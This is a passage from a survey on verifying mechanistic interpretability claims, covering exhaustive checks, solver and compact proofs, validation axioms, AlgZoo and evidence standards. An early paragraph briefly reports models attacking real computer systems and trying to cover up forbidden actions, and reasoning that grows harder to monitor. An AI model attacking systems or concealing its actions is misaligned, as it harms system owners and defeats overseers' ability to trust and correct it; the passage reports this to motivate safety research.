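Two of the leading interpretability teams have nevertheless moved away from the goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now wants to work directly on problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well, to choose those where its skills give it an advantage, and to measure its progress empirically. Measuring progress this way addresses a weakness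 of the older programme, in which a team could produce ever more detailed circuits without knowing whether it was getting closer to understanding the model. A team that tries to detect or correct a particular behaviour can test whether it has succeeded.

A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change. Its long-term aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours both research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months and new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

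Part of the reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The less people can learn from what a model writes, the more they need methods that examine its activations. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

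These reasons are about urgency. The two teams expect narrower questions to be more useful in the near future, but that doesn't show that full reverse engineering is impossible. For example, researchers investigating an attack on a real system may need to know whether the model represented its situation as a simulation. They can look for that one variable and test its influence on the model's decision without describing every step that led to the decision.

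## Proving a description correct over a stated set of inputs

A program can pass every test in a large random sample and still be wrong. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Jonathan Lee, Narmeen Oozeer and Philip Quirke describe a Transformer Program, a network that converts into readable Python, that learned to count how many times each symbol occurred in an input of up to seven symbols. It wrote the count at each symbol's position. It got every answer right on its test sample, but when given seven copies of the symbol 4, it answered "six" at every position.

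The code shows that the program correctly counts seven 4s but has to choose its answer from a list of labels taken from the training data. The list ends at six because no training example contained the same symbol seven times.

With six possible symbols, there are 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols, and only six of them repeat one symbol seven times. A random sample of 2,000 inputs has less than a 4% chance of including any of those six. A perfect score on the sample would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.15%, which still allows about 500 wrong answers across all the inputs. Running every input would find every error. A mathematical proof can also cover every input without running them all, but the accuracy it guarantees may be lower than the model's actual accuracy.

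### Checking every input

Lee and colleagues ran all 335,922 inputs through another network of the same design and found 42 errors, all involving a symbol that occurred six or seven times. In 36 of these cases the right answer was six, which was on the list of labels, so the missing label was not the only fault. The team then retrained the network from five random starting points, with many more examples of high counts, and all five versions answered every input correctly.

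The same remedy worked badly for sorting. One sorting program had a perfect score on its test sample but turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. About 30 retraining runs with different mixtures of examples produced only one network that sorted all 19,530 inputs in its domain. Picking the best of 30 runs would inflate a score based on a sample, but it doesn't inflate this one because every input was tested. The 29 or so failures still show that the training method is unreliable.

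A description can correctly predict all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them. For example, "count the matching symbols and report the number" predicts all 335,922 answers of one of the retrained counting networks, but it gets the last step wrong. When this network reads seven 4s, it counts seven at each position and then adds the seven counts to get 49. The count of seven alone favours the answer "six", and the sum of 49 changes the answer to "seven".

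To check a mechanism exhaustively, researchers also have to run every intervention. This is feasible for the film template, which has at most 680 prompts and so at most 462,400 ways to pair a base prompt with a source prompt. Researchers could run every exchange in GPT-2 small for each variable in the sentiment algorithm.

### Searching for a counterexample

A solver can look for errors without running the inputs one by one. Lee and colleagues used the solver Z3, which decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. They translated the network and the rules of the task into constraints, then used Z3 to check whether any input of a given length would produce a wrong answer. If Z3 found one, they ran it through the Python program to confirm the error. If Z3 showed that none existed, the network was correct at that length, provided the translation into constraints was accurate.

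Using a solver isn't always faster than running every input. On a harder counting task, Z3 took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on inputs six symbols long, and did not finish within eight hours on inputs seven symbols long. The team instead ran all 279,936 seven-symbol inputs.

Running every input is impossible when inputs have no maximum length, but a solver may still find a proof. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) take this approach with C-RASP, a version of RASP built around counting. They translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has powerful checking tools. These tools can then check, for example, whether two programs accept the same strings, however long. No tool can answer every such question, because the general problem is undecidable. On their benchmarks, finding a program from examples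 and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

These proofs are about programs, which Jiang and colleagues learn from examples rather than from a transformer's weights. A proof would apply to a trained network only if someone also proved that the network and the program always agree. The decompiled programs of Huang and colleagues don't meet this condition, because they were only required to agree with the network on 90% of sampled inputs.

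### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

GPT-2 small's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion inputs of just two tokens, so checking every input soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues use knowledge of a model's mechanism to avoid most of this computation. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model.

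Researchers count a proof's length in arithmetic operations and compare the accuracy it guarantees with the model's true accuracy. Without understanding the model, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 0%, which takes no computation, or run the model on every input, which is exact but slow. An explanation of how the model works lets the program that computes the guarantee handle many inputs together. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weaker but still true.

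#### The largest of four numbers

As a test case, Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The number 15 gets about 97% of the attention in the input 15, 12, 10, 9 but only about 53% in 15, 14, 14, 14, so near ties are the difficult cases for a proof.

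The team wrote 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check simplified inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, with cruder bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

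The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The team proved that if the model is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it must be right on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof is another 16 times shorter because it also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

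The last column gives the number of values that someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right. With no explanation, the number is about a billion, since there are 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The proofs that use more of the explanation leave only a few thousand. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values to measure, which supports the idea that proof length measures understanding.

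#### Assuming the worst

Shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume the worst case for everything they don't calculate. In effect, a proof sets the unexplained parts of a model to the values that would hurt its performance most, whereas ordinary ablation sets them to zero or an average.

Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts. If the last number in the input is even, the parts are 10 and 0, and if it is odd, they are 0 and 10, so the lead is always 10. But a proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0. A proof that uses the fact that both parts depend on the same number can guarantee 10. A technique based on this idea accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table.

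The same proof also gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely, meaning those whose attention came closer to depending on a single scale of size. For the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in guarantees between models.

The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is that small errors add up. The attention calculation multiplies four matrices, and a simple approximation of their product is accurate. But approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combined in the worst way overestimated the error by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee worthless. The real errors mostly don't combine that way, but there may be no short explanation why. A model with many layers has many more places where such errors could add up.

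Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because these proofs measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, however it was produced. The results so far are only a first step, since the models had no MLPs or layer normalisation, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

### Comparing rival explanations of one network

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare conflicting explanations of how networks with one hidden layer combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. According to one earlier study, such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. According to another, the neurons sort rearrangements into classes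 called cosets and use these to rule out wrong answers.

In the new explanation, each part of the network uses a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced ones, and every rearrangement shuffles the vectors in the set. The score for a candidate answer therefore depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so a network that followed this explanation exactly would be right on every question if it was right on one.

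The proof uses this symmetry in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. For each question, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the question as correct only if the margin is larger than this limit.

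If the margin is 10 and the difference is at most 4, the real network must give the right answer. If the difference could be as much as 12, the answer counts as wrong in the proof, although the network may well get it right.

Wu and colleagues applied this proof to 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every question. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but for about half, the accuracy it could guarantee was close to 0%. Their proof based on cosets could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of the 100.

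The failures led the team to look more closely at the networks with poor guarantees. The explanation did not apply to many of them, for instance because some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. Excluding these networks raised the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%.

The group that proposed the coset explanation had supported it with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that they knew could not work that way, and the results again favored the coset explanation. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence that the explanation was right, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

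A short proof with a tight guarantee is strong evidence that the explanation captures something important about the network, but a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the explanation, because researchers have to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a calculation and may do it clumsily. In this case, the earlier group's observations about cosets were true and follow from the new explanation, but they were too incomplete to support a proof.

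### Axioms for checking every step

A guarantee of accuracy covers only the final answer. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four axioms that also cover the intermediate steps. The paper divides the model and the algorithm into the same number of steps and defines two translations for each step: $\alpha_i$ turns the model's activations after step $i$ into the algorithm's variables, and $\gamma_i$ turns the variables back into activations.

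Let $t$ be the whole model, $t_{\le i}$ its first $i$ steps and $t_{>i}$ the rest. Let $h_i$ be step $i$ of the algorithm and $h_{\le i}$ its first $i$ steps. Each equation must hold for a random input $x$ with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$:

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$ |
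| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ |

The equivalence axioms compare the algorithm's variables with those read from the model. The replaceability axioms put the algorithm's results into the model and check that the final answer stays the same. Both kinds have a "component" version, which tests one step at a time using the model's own values as input, and a "prefix" version, which runs the algorithm from the beginning, so errors in earlier steps can build up.

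Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. Its inputs were formulas with ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$", and up to five variables that can each be true or false. The model had to decide whether any assignment of values makes all ten clauses true, and it was right 99.76% of the time. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

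1. The first layer collects the two parts of each clause at the position of the second part.
2. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons test the formula against particular assignments, of which there are 32.
3. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model answers that the formula can be satisfied.

The team wrote two versions of the second step. In the simple version, a neuron becomes active if the formula is true under any assignment on that neuron's list. The detailed version uses decision trees, which also allow some assignments to make a neuron less active. The table gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate:

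| Check of the second step | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Keeping the model's answer after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version matches the model's answers better than the detailed version does, but it is much worse at predicting what the neurons do, which only the equivalence axioms test. A researcher who tested only outputs would therefore prefer the less faithful description. Even the detailed version is wrong about at least one neuron on nearly a fifth of the formulas.

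The results also depend on when two internal values count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to the circular algorithm for modular addition from Nanda and colleagues. The algorithm matched the model perfectly when they treated values as equal whenever the difference had no effect on later steps. When they instead compared the second step's values rounded to one decimal place, the match failed completely. The first standard ignores harmless variation, but it makes the equivalence axioms less able to detect a wrong step.

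The team checked the axioms on samples, so the results are statistical evidence, not proof. For the first step in the 2-SAT model, a perfect match on the test set implies, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.004% on formulas generated the same way. In a small enough domain, researchers could make the comparisons the axioms specify on every input.

### A verified circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

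*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves several properties of a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The task is again to close a quotation with the matching mark, single or double. The domain $D$ is a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of mark.

Let $d_C(x)$ be the mark that circuit $C$ chooses for prompt $x$, and $P(x)$ the mark chosen by a short program. $C \setminus e$ is the circuit without connection $e$. The final residual stream is $r(x)$, and $G$ turns it into a choice of mark. The four properties are:

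| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| The circuit agrees with the program | $\forall x \in D:\ d_C(x) = P(x)$ |
| Irrelevant changes make no difference | $\forall x, x' \in D:\ R(x,x') \Rightarrow d_C(x) = d_C(x')$ |
| Every connection matters | $\forall e\ \exists x \in D:\ d_C(x) \ne d_{C \setminus e}(x)$ |
| Small disturbances make no difference | $\forall x \in D:\ \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \Rightarrow G(r(x)+\eta) = G(r(x))$ |

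$R(x,x')$ means that the prompts $x$ and $x'$ differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the quoted text. In the last property, a disturbance $\eta$ can change every coordinate of the residual stream by up to $\epsilon$.

For a list of 1,280 prompts, a computer can check the first three properties by running them all. The second even follows from the first if the program ignores the quoted text. The fourth can't be checked this way, because there are infinitely many possible disturbances. Without layer normalisation, though, the largest safe disturbance has a simple formula:

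$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{lead of the right mark}}{\sum_k |u_k - v_k|}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the model's output vectors for the right and the wrong mark. If the right mark's score is 3 higher and the absolute differences between the coordinates of $u$ and $v$ add up to 150, no disturbance smaller than 0.02 per coordinate can change the answer.

#### Building the circuit

Somani first looked for a circuit that already existed in the model and tested each candidate on new prompts. Small circuits came close but were not exact. One for quotation marks was right on 511 of 512 prompts. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit got all 512 right only when it included all 144 attention heads.

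Somani then changed the model to make the proof possible. The original model was similar in size to OpenAI's GPT-2 but had simpler attention and activation functions. Somani removed its layer normalisation and replaced two attention heads with short programs that compute where to attend using the tokens and their positions. Further training changed only the weights that determine what these two heads copy and write.

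The final circuit's three connections run from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to one of the program heads, and from that head to the output. The circuit has all four properties on the 1,280 prompts. If any connection is missing, the circuit gets 640 of the prompts wrong, all with the same kind of quotation mark. The smallest safe disturbance for any prompt is about 0.015, above the required 0.01. The checks took 67 seconds.

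Somani says the proof applies to a "constructed and calibrated artifact", not to a mechanism found in the original model. The proof doesn't show that the original heads followed the programs, or that the circuit works on other prompts. Somani reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

The model also has another way to do the task. Before the programs were installed, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98%) correctly with both of the original heads removed. Removing the program heads from the changed model gives the same result. The proof therefore describes a way to do the task that is sufficient by itself, but that the full model doesn't need for most of the prompts.

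For circuits that researchers don't want to change, Somani trains a small substitute network to copy the circuit's answers, then uses a solver to compare the substitute with a proposed program. On one quotation task, the program matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found that it was wrong on a short sequence made up of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. This method finds errors that a dataset misses, but a proof that the program and the substitute agree would apply to the original circuit only if the substitute matches the circuit on every input in the domain.

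### AlgZoo and the limit of full understanding

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters to show how little people fully understand of even tiny networks. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believe they more or less understand one with 32 parameters, but they did not succeed in understanding one with 432 despite substantial effort.

ARC's standard for explaining why a network performs well requires researchers to estimate its accuracy from its weights, without measuring it on examples. Unlike a proof, the estimate doesn't have to assume the worst case, so small errors need not add up to a useless result. Gross and colleagues, whose work ARC funded, suggest a similar relaxation to avoid this buildup of errors.

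Hilton describes two ways to judge such an estimate. One is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that the explanation doesn't account for, measured in bits. Checking something that had an even chance of being true adds one bit. By this measure, researchers fully understand the network if the total is no higher than the number of bits that training used to select it.

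#### Ten parameters

ARC focused most on networks that read a list of numbers in order and report the position of the second largest. The smallest of these networks has 10 parameters and handles two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets about one input in 13,000 wrong.

The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ vary between six regions of the input space. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they are, to within about one part in $2^{11}$. This gives an error rate of

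$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to achieve the same precision. The surprise comes from three sources:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters and sizes of 4 of them | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in 4 regions | 4 |
| Near equality of the coefficients, in 2 regions | 22 |
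| Total | 40 |

ARC considers this full understanding because training plausibly needed about 40 bits to make the coefficients so nearly equal. This estimate is judged rather than measured, which is a weakness of the standard.

#### From 32 to 432 parameters

Checking each region separately doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the input. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but they are less certain that they fully understand this network.

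The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, handles ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Some of it is easy to read. Two of its neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, the first takes the sum of their previous values. The second takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 3, 5, 2 they do this:

| After reading | 3 | 5 | 2 |
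|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Second neuron | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum, the largest so far | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Three more neurons compute related quantities, such as the largest number when one input is left out. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it uses 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the original network's neurons to it. Most of the other 11 neurons in the original have dense connections that the researchers could not interpret. They also did not work out how the small errors in their descriptions of the first five neurons affect the answer.

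By the standards of most circuit research, this would be a good partial explanation, with named variables and rules for computing them. According to *AlgZoo*, it is incomplete because nobody has used it to produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. It is also hard to improve on sampling for such a small network, because 10,000 random inputs would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

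Researchers can reasonably reject this standard for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-2 stores sentiment at a particular word doesn't need to predict the model's overall accuracy. The result is more of a problem for researchers who want to understand whole language models, because such models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. ARC would regard an estimate that matched random sampling on the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough, and GPT-2 small has more than 200,000 times as many parameters.

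## What separates a proposed mechanism from a verified one

ARC and most circuit researchers would judge the same partial explanation differently, so calling something a "mechanism" doesn't indicate how strong the evidence for it is. It helps to grade mechanisms by their evidence as proposed, causally supported or verified.

### Three grades of evidence

A proposed mechanism fits what researchers have observed but has not yet survived a test it could have failed. It must specify the variables, steps, model parts and domain precisely enough for others to test. The usual evidence is an attention pattern or the accuracy of a trained classifier. Almost any part of the proposal may still be wrong, including the assumption that the model uses the variable at all. At this stage, a careful author would write "the attention of heads 7.1 and 7.5 is consistent with storage at 'movie'" rather than "GPT-2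 stores sentiment at 'movie'".

A mechanism is causally supported when researchers have changed parts of the model and got the results that the description predicts on a sample of inputs, while comparable changes elsewhere had little effect. The description may still fail on other inputs, another algorithm may predict the same results, or the intervention may work through a route the model doesn't normally use. The wording of a claim should therefore include the intervention and the inputs, as in "patching this direction at the emotional words switched 58% of GPT-2 small's predictions on film-template prompts". It is also safer to write "a circuit for sentiment" than "the circuit for sentiment", which implies that there is no other.

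A mechanism is verified when researchers have shown, by proof or by checking every case, that it matches the model over its whole declared domain. The check has to cover the steps as well as the answers. One retrained counting network gave every predicted answer, but its last step differed from the prediction. Even a verified mechanism may fail outside its domain, and a proof may apply to a slightly different object from the running model. Somani, for example, proved properties of a copy of the quotation-mark circuit that uses exact fractions. The copy's scores differ from the running circuit's by at most about 0.00000001. Somani also lists separately what the study verified, what it only measured and what it does not claim, a practice other authors would do well to follow.

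The steps of a description can have different grades. The description as a whole should get the grade of its weakest step.

### Wording that goes beyond the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give similar advice based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, the effect of an intervention, and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened on one particular occasion if something had been different. In one of their examples, a classifier reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. This supports the claim "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12", but not "the model represents sentiment at layer 12".

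They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method had established. A common example was writing "the circuit" after a patching experiment.

This percentage is uncertain because language models did the classifying. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main figure with some human oversight, and when seven models repeated the task, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The classification also ignored hedges such as "may encode", so it measures how a hurried reader might understand a sentence rather than what its author meant. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", which its checklist for authors treats as a claim about association but its coding rules put on the highest rung. Authors can avoid the problem by reporting what they changed and what happened.

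### An audit of ten papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an intervention establishes a causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't work through a normally dormant route. A large patching effect can't confirm this, because in the subspace illusion a patch produces a large effect through such a route. Lin and Liu object to reporting a score, such as faithfulness, instead of stating the assumptions.

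They coded ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, including the name-tracking study by Wang and colleagues:

| What they coded | Possible codes | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | Explicit with its basis / explicit without / implicit / none | 0 / 2 / 8 / 0 |
| Assumptions in the main text | Own section / partial discussion / none | 0 / 6 / 4 |
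| Test that could count against the claim | Yes / sensitivity analysis only / none | 0 / 3 / 7 |
| Score offered in place of assumptions | Yes / partly / no | 5 / 3 / 2 |

The two papers that distinguished scores from assumptions were both about failures of interpretability methods. One was Makelov and colleagues' study of the subspace illusion.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts don't show how common these practices are. Some of the codes are also debatable. The name-tracking paper by Wang and colleagues got "none" for tests that could count against its claim, but their completeness test did count against their circuit. They had therefore tested one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu fault them for not stating.

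Two people then coded 30 papers independently. They agreed 77% of the time on whether a score replaced a paper's assumptions, but only 57% of the time on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.43 and 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 of the papers had a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

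Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, and Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found such a section in the main text. The evidence therefore comes from the original ten papers.

The proposed remedy is still reasonable. Authors would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how they establish it. In a numbered section, they would list each assumption, give a test or possible finding that would count against it, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. For the sentiment study, one assumption might be that patching along the DAS direction doesn't activate a dormant route. A much smaller effect from patching the whole residual stream at the same place would count against this assumption. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections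 could become boilerplate, and want guidance to help reviewers recognise when they do.

### A proposal for continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that review should continue after publication. It starts from the conflicting explanations of networks that combine rearrangements, both of which had passed peer review. It proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for a paper. Each claim would link to the evidence it depends on, and if an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would notify people who follow the claims that rely on it.

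Results of this kind exist but are easy to miss. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a researcher described retesting the name-tracking circuit with causal scrubbing. The test recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, compared with the 87% that Wang and colleagues had reported for their own test. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and someone who read only the original paper would not know about the retest.

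#### Grades and a checklist for minimal circuits

Lan and colleagues also sketch a grading system for claims that a circuit is minimal. An automatic system would combine several measurements, such as how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection, into a score between 0 and 1. Thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.60 would convert the score into a grade from A to E. They offer this only as an illustration and don't grade a real circuit with it. A high grade would mean the circuit has few unnecessary parts, but a description of what the circuit's parts do could still be wrong.

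They also built a simple tool in which a language model reads a written explanation and checks it against ten requirements:

1. It claims a minimal or sparse circuit.
2. The circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.
3. The circuit is necessary for it.
4. The circuit is small.
5. The result holds on new or different data.
6. The examples are not hand-picked.
7. Interventions support the claim.
8. The method fails on null models.
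9. The result holds for different random starting points.
10. The authors explored ties during pruning.

The last requirement matters when a search removes the least important component at each step. If two components tie for least important, the final circuit can depend on which one is removed first. A toy explanation of the name-tracking task met the first eight requirements and failed the last two.

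The tool's main weakness is that it checks whether a text reports evidence, not whether the evidence is sound. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes evaluating interpretability research by running its code. In one of its examples, a write-up says a circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random. The ten requirements also omit completeness, the criterion that the actual name-tracking circuit failed.

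#### Objections to the proposal

Lan and colleagues argue that a method needs an audit even if it works in practice, because someone still has to define "works" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. They also respond to the objection that the field is too young, or changes too fast, for standards. They say that guidelines can change too, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last.

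Getting people to use the platform is a harder problem. Lan and colleagues presented the proposal at the ACL conference in July 2026, but they have yet to recruit the active users it depends on. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, and it is unclear whether public reviewer profiles, one of the proposed incentives, would change that. But the need for checking is growing. Tan argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that AI agents can already run interpretability experiments, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting their work.

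### Questions to ask about a claimed mechanism

Readers don't have to wait for new rules or platforms. They can ask seven questions about any claimed mechanism:

1. **Which inputs does it cover?** The number of prompts can be misleading. Somani discarded a pilot dataset of 128 prompts that turned out to contain only 16 different ones, each repeated eight times.
2. **Which model does it describe?** It may be the original model, an altered version or a simplified replacement.
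3. **Which measure did the researchers use?** Lan and colleagues give an invented example of a medical model in which some components seem to raise the probability of "urgent", but have little or no effect on the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent".
4. **Which rival explanations remain?** McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, writes about scientific data, not the insides of models, but one recommendation applies here too. If the evidence fits several mechanisms, researchers should report them all instead of telling a single story.
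5. **Which null model did it beat?** The same method should fail on a random network, direction or circuit.
6. **How much of the behaviour is unexplained?** *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* includes estimates of coverage among its requirements for auditors, and concludes that current methods can't yet translate circuits into a domain expert's terms with a reliable estimate of this kind.
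7. **Did the researchers fix the test in advance?** If they didn't, they may have chosen the prompts or the measure that gave the best result.

Patching experiments are cheap, and a researcher who tries enough components, prompts and measures will probably find an impressive combination. Preregistration, recording the predictions and the analysis before seeing the results, limits this. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages researchers from searching for a good result. The paper is responding to people who think preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

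Some recent studies of neural networks preregister their predictions or analyses. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction with its outcome. It also specified in advance seven results that would refute its hypotheses, and two of them occurred. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) separates registered predictions from later analyses. After repeating its experiments on a second dataset, it limited one finding to the first dataset. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists the analyses that were not preregistered, so readers can give those less weight.

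Somani's search for a bracket circuit shows why the test also needs new data. The first circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Somani added those new prompts to the selection data and searched again, and the next circuit was right on 255 of another 256 new prompts.

### Seven mechanisms compared

The table applies these questions to mechanisms from earlier sections. "None known" means no known record of a test fixed in advance, though the researchers may still have chosen the test before seeing the results.

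| Mechanism | Model and inputs | Measure | Rival or open point | Null model or control | Unexplained | Fixed in advance | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 small, film template | Logit difference | How the two words combine | Random directions, in Pythia | 25% of a full reversal | Held-out words, for the direction only | Causally supported |
| Negation | Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | Right answers | Opposite or default answer | Same change in other layers | 32% of answers still wrong | None known | Proposed |
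| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small, 15 templates | Logit difference | Circuits with fewer connections | Random circuits | 13% of the logit difference | None known | Causally supported |
| Modular addition | One-layer network, all 12,769 inputs | Logits and loss | How the network multiplies | Removing other frequencies | 5% of the variation in logits | None known | Causally supported |
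| Decompiled RASP program | Small transformers, sampled strings | Same output as the model | Other programs that agree as well | Models that fail on long inputs | 5% of inputs on average | Conjecture from 2023 | Causally supported |
| Head replaced by code | GPT-2 small, simple stories | Overlap and perplexity | Some heads may hardly matter | Deletion and mismatched programs | 18% of attention, and what heads copy | None known | Causally supported, for attention only |
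| Solver-checked quote circuit | Altered GPT-2-sized model, 1,280 prompts | Exact agreement | Backup route, right on 98% of prompts | Removing each connection | Nothing within the domain | Yes, with one rule later changed | Verified |

The percentages in the "unexplained" column measure different things, so they can't rank the mechanisms.

The sentiment algorithm is causally supported because patching one direction changes the model's answers as predicted, although the evidence that sentiment is stored at "movie" consists of small shifts. The account of negation is only proposed, because two of its four steps rest on a classifier and a small manual check, and it hasn't been tested on sentiment. The name-tracking circuit is causally supported because it correctly predicted the model's errors when both names appear twice, but it failed the completeness test.

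The mechanism for modular addition is the closest to being verified of those found in unaltered models, but its formula is approximate and nobody has isolated the multiplication step. The RASP programs are causally supported because removing the connections they leave out barely changed the models' behaviour on sampled inputs. The Python programs for attention heads are also causally supported, because GPT-2 small predicted text better with the code than with the heads deleted, but the code doesn't describe what the heads copy.

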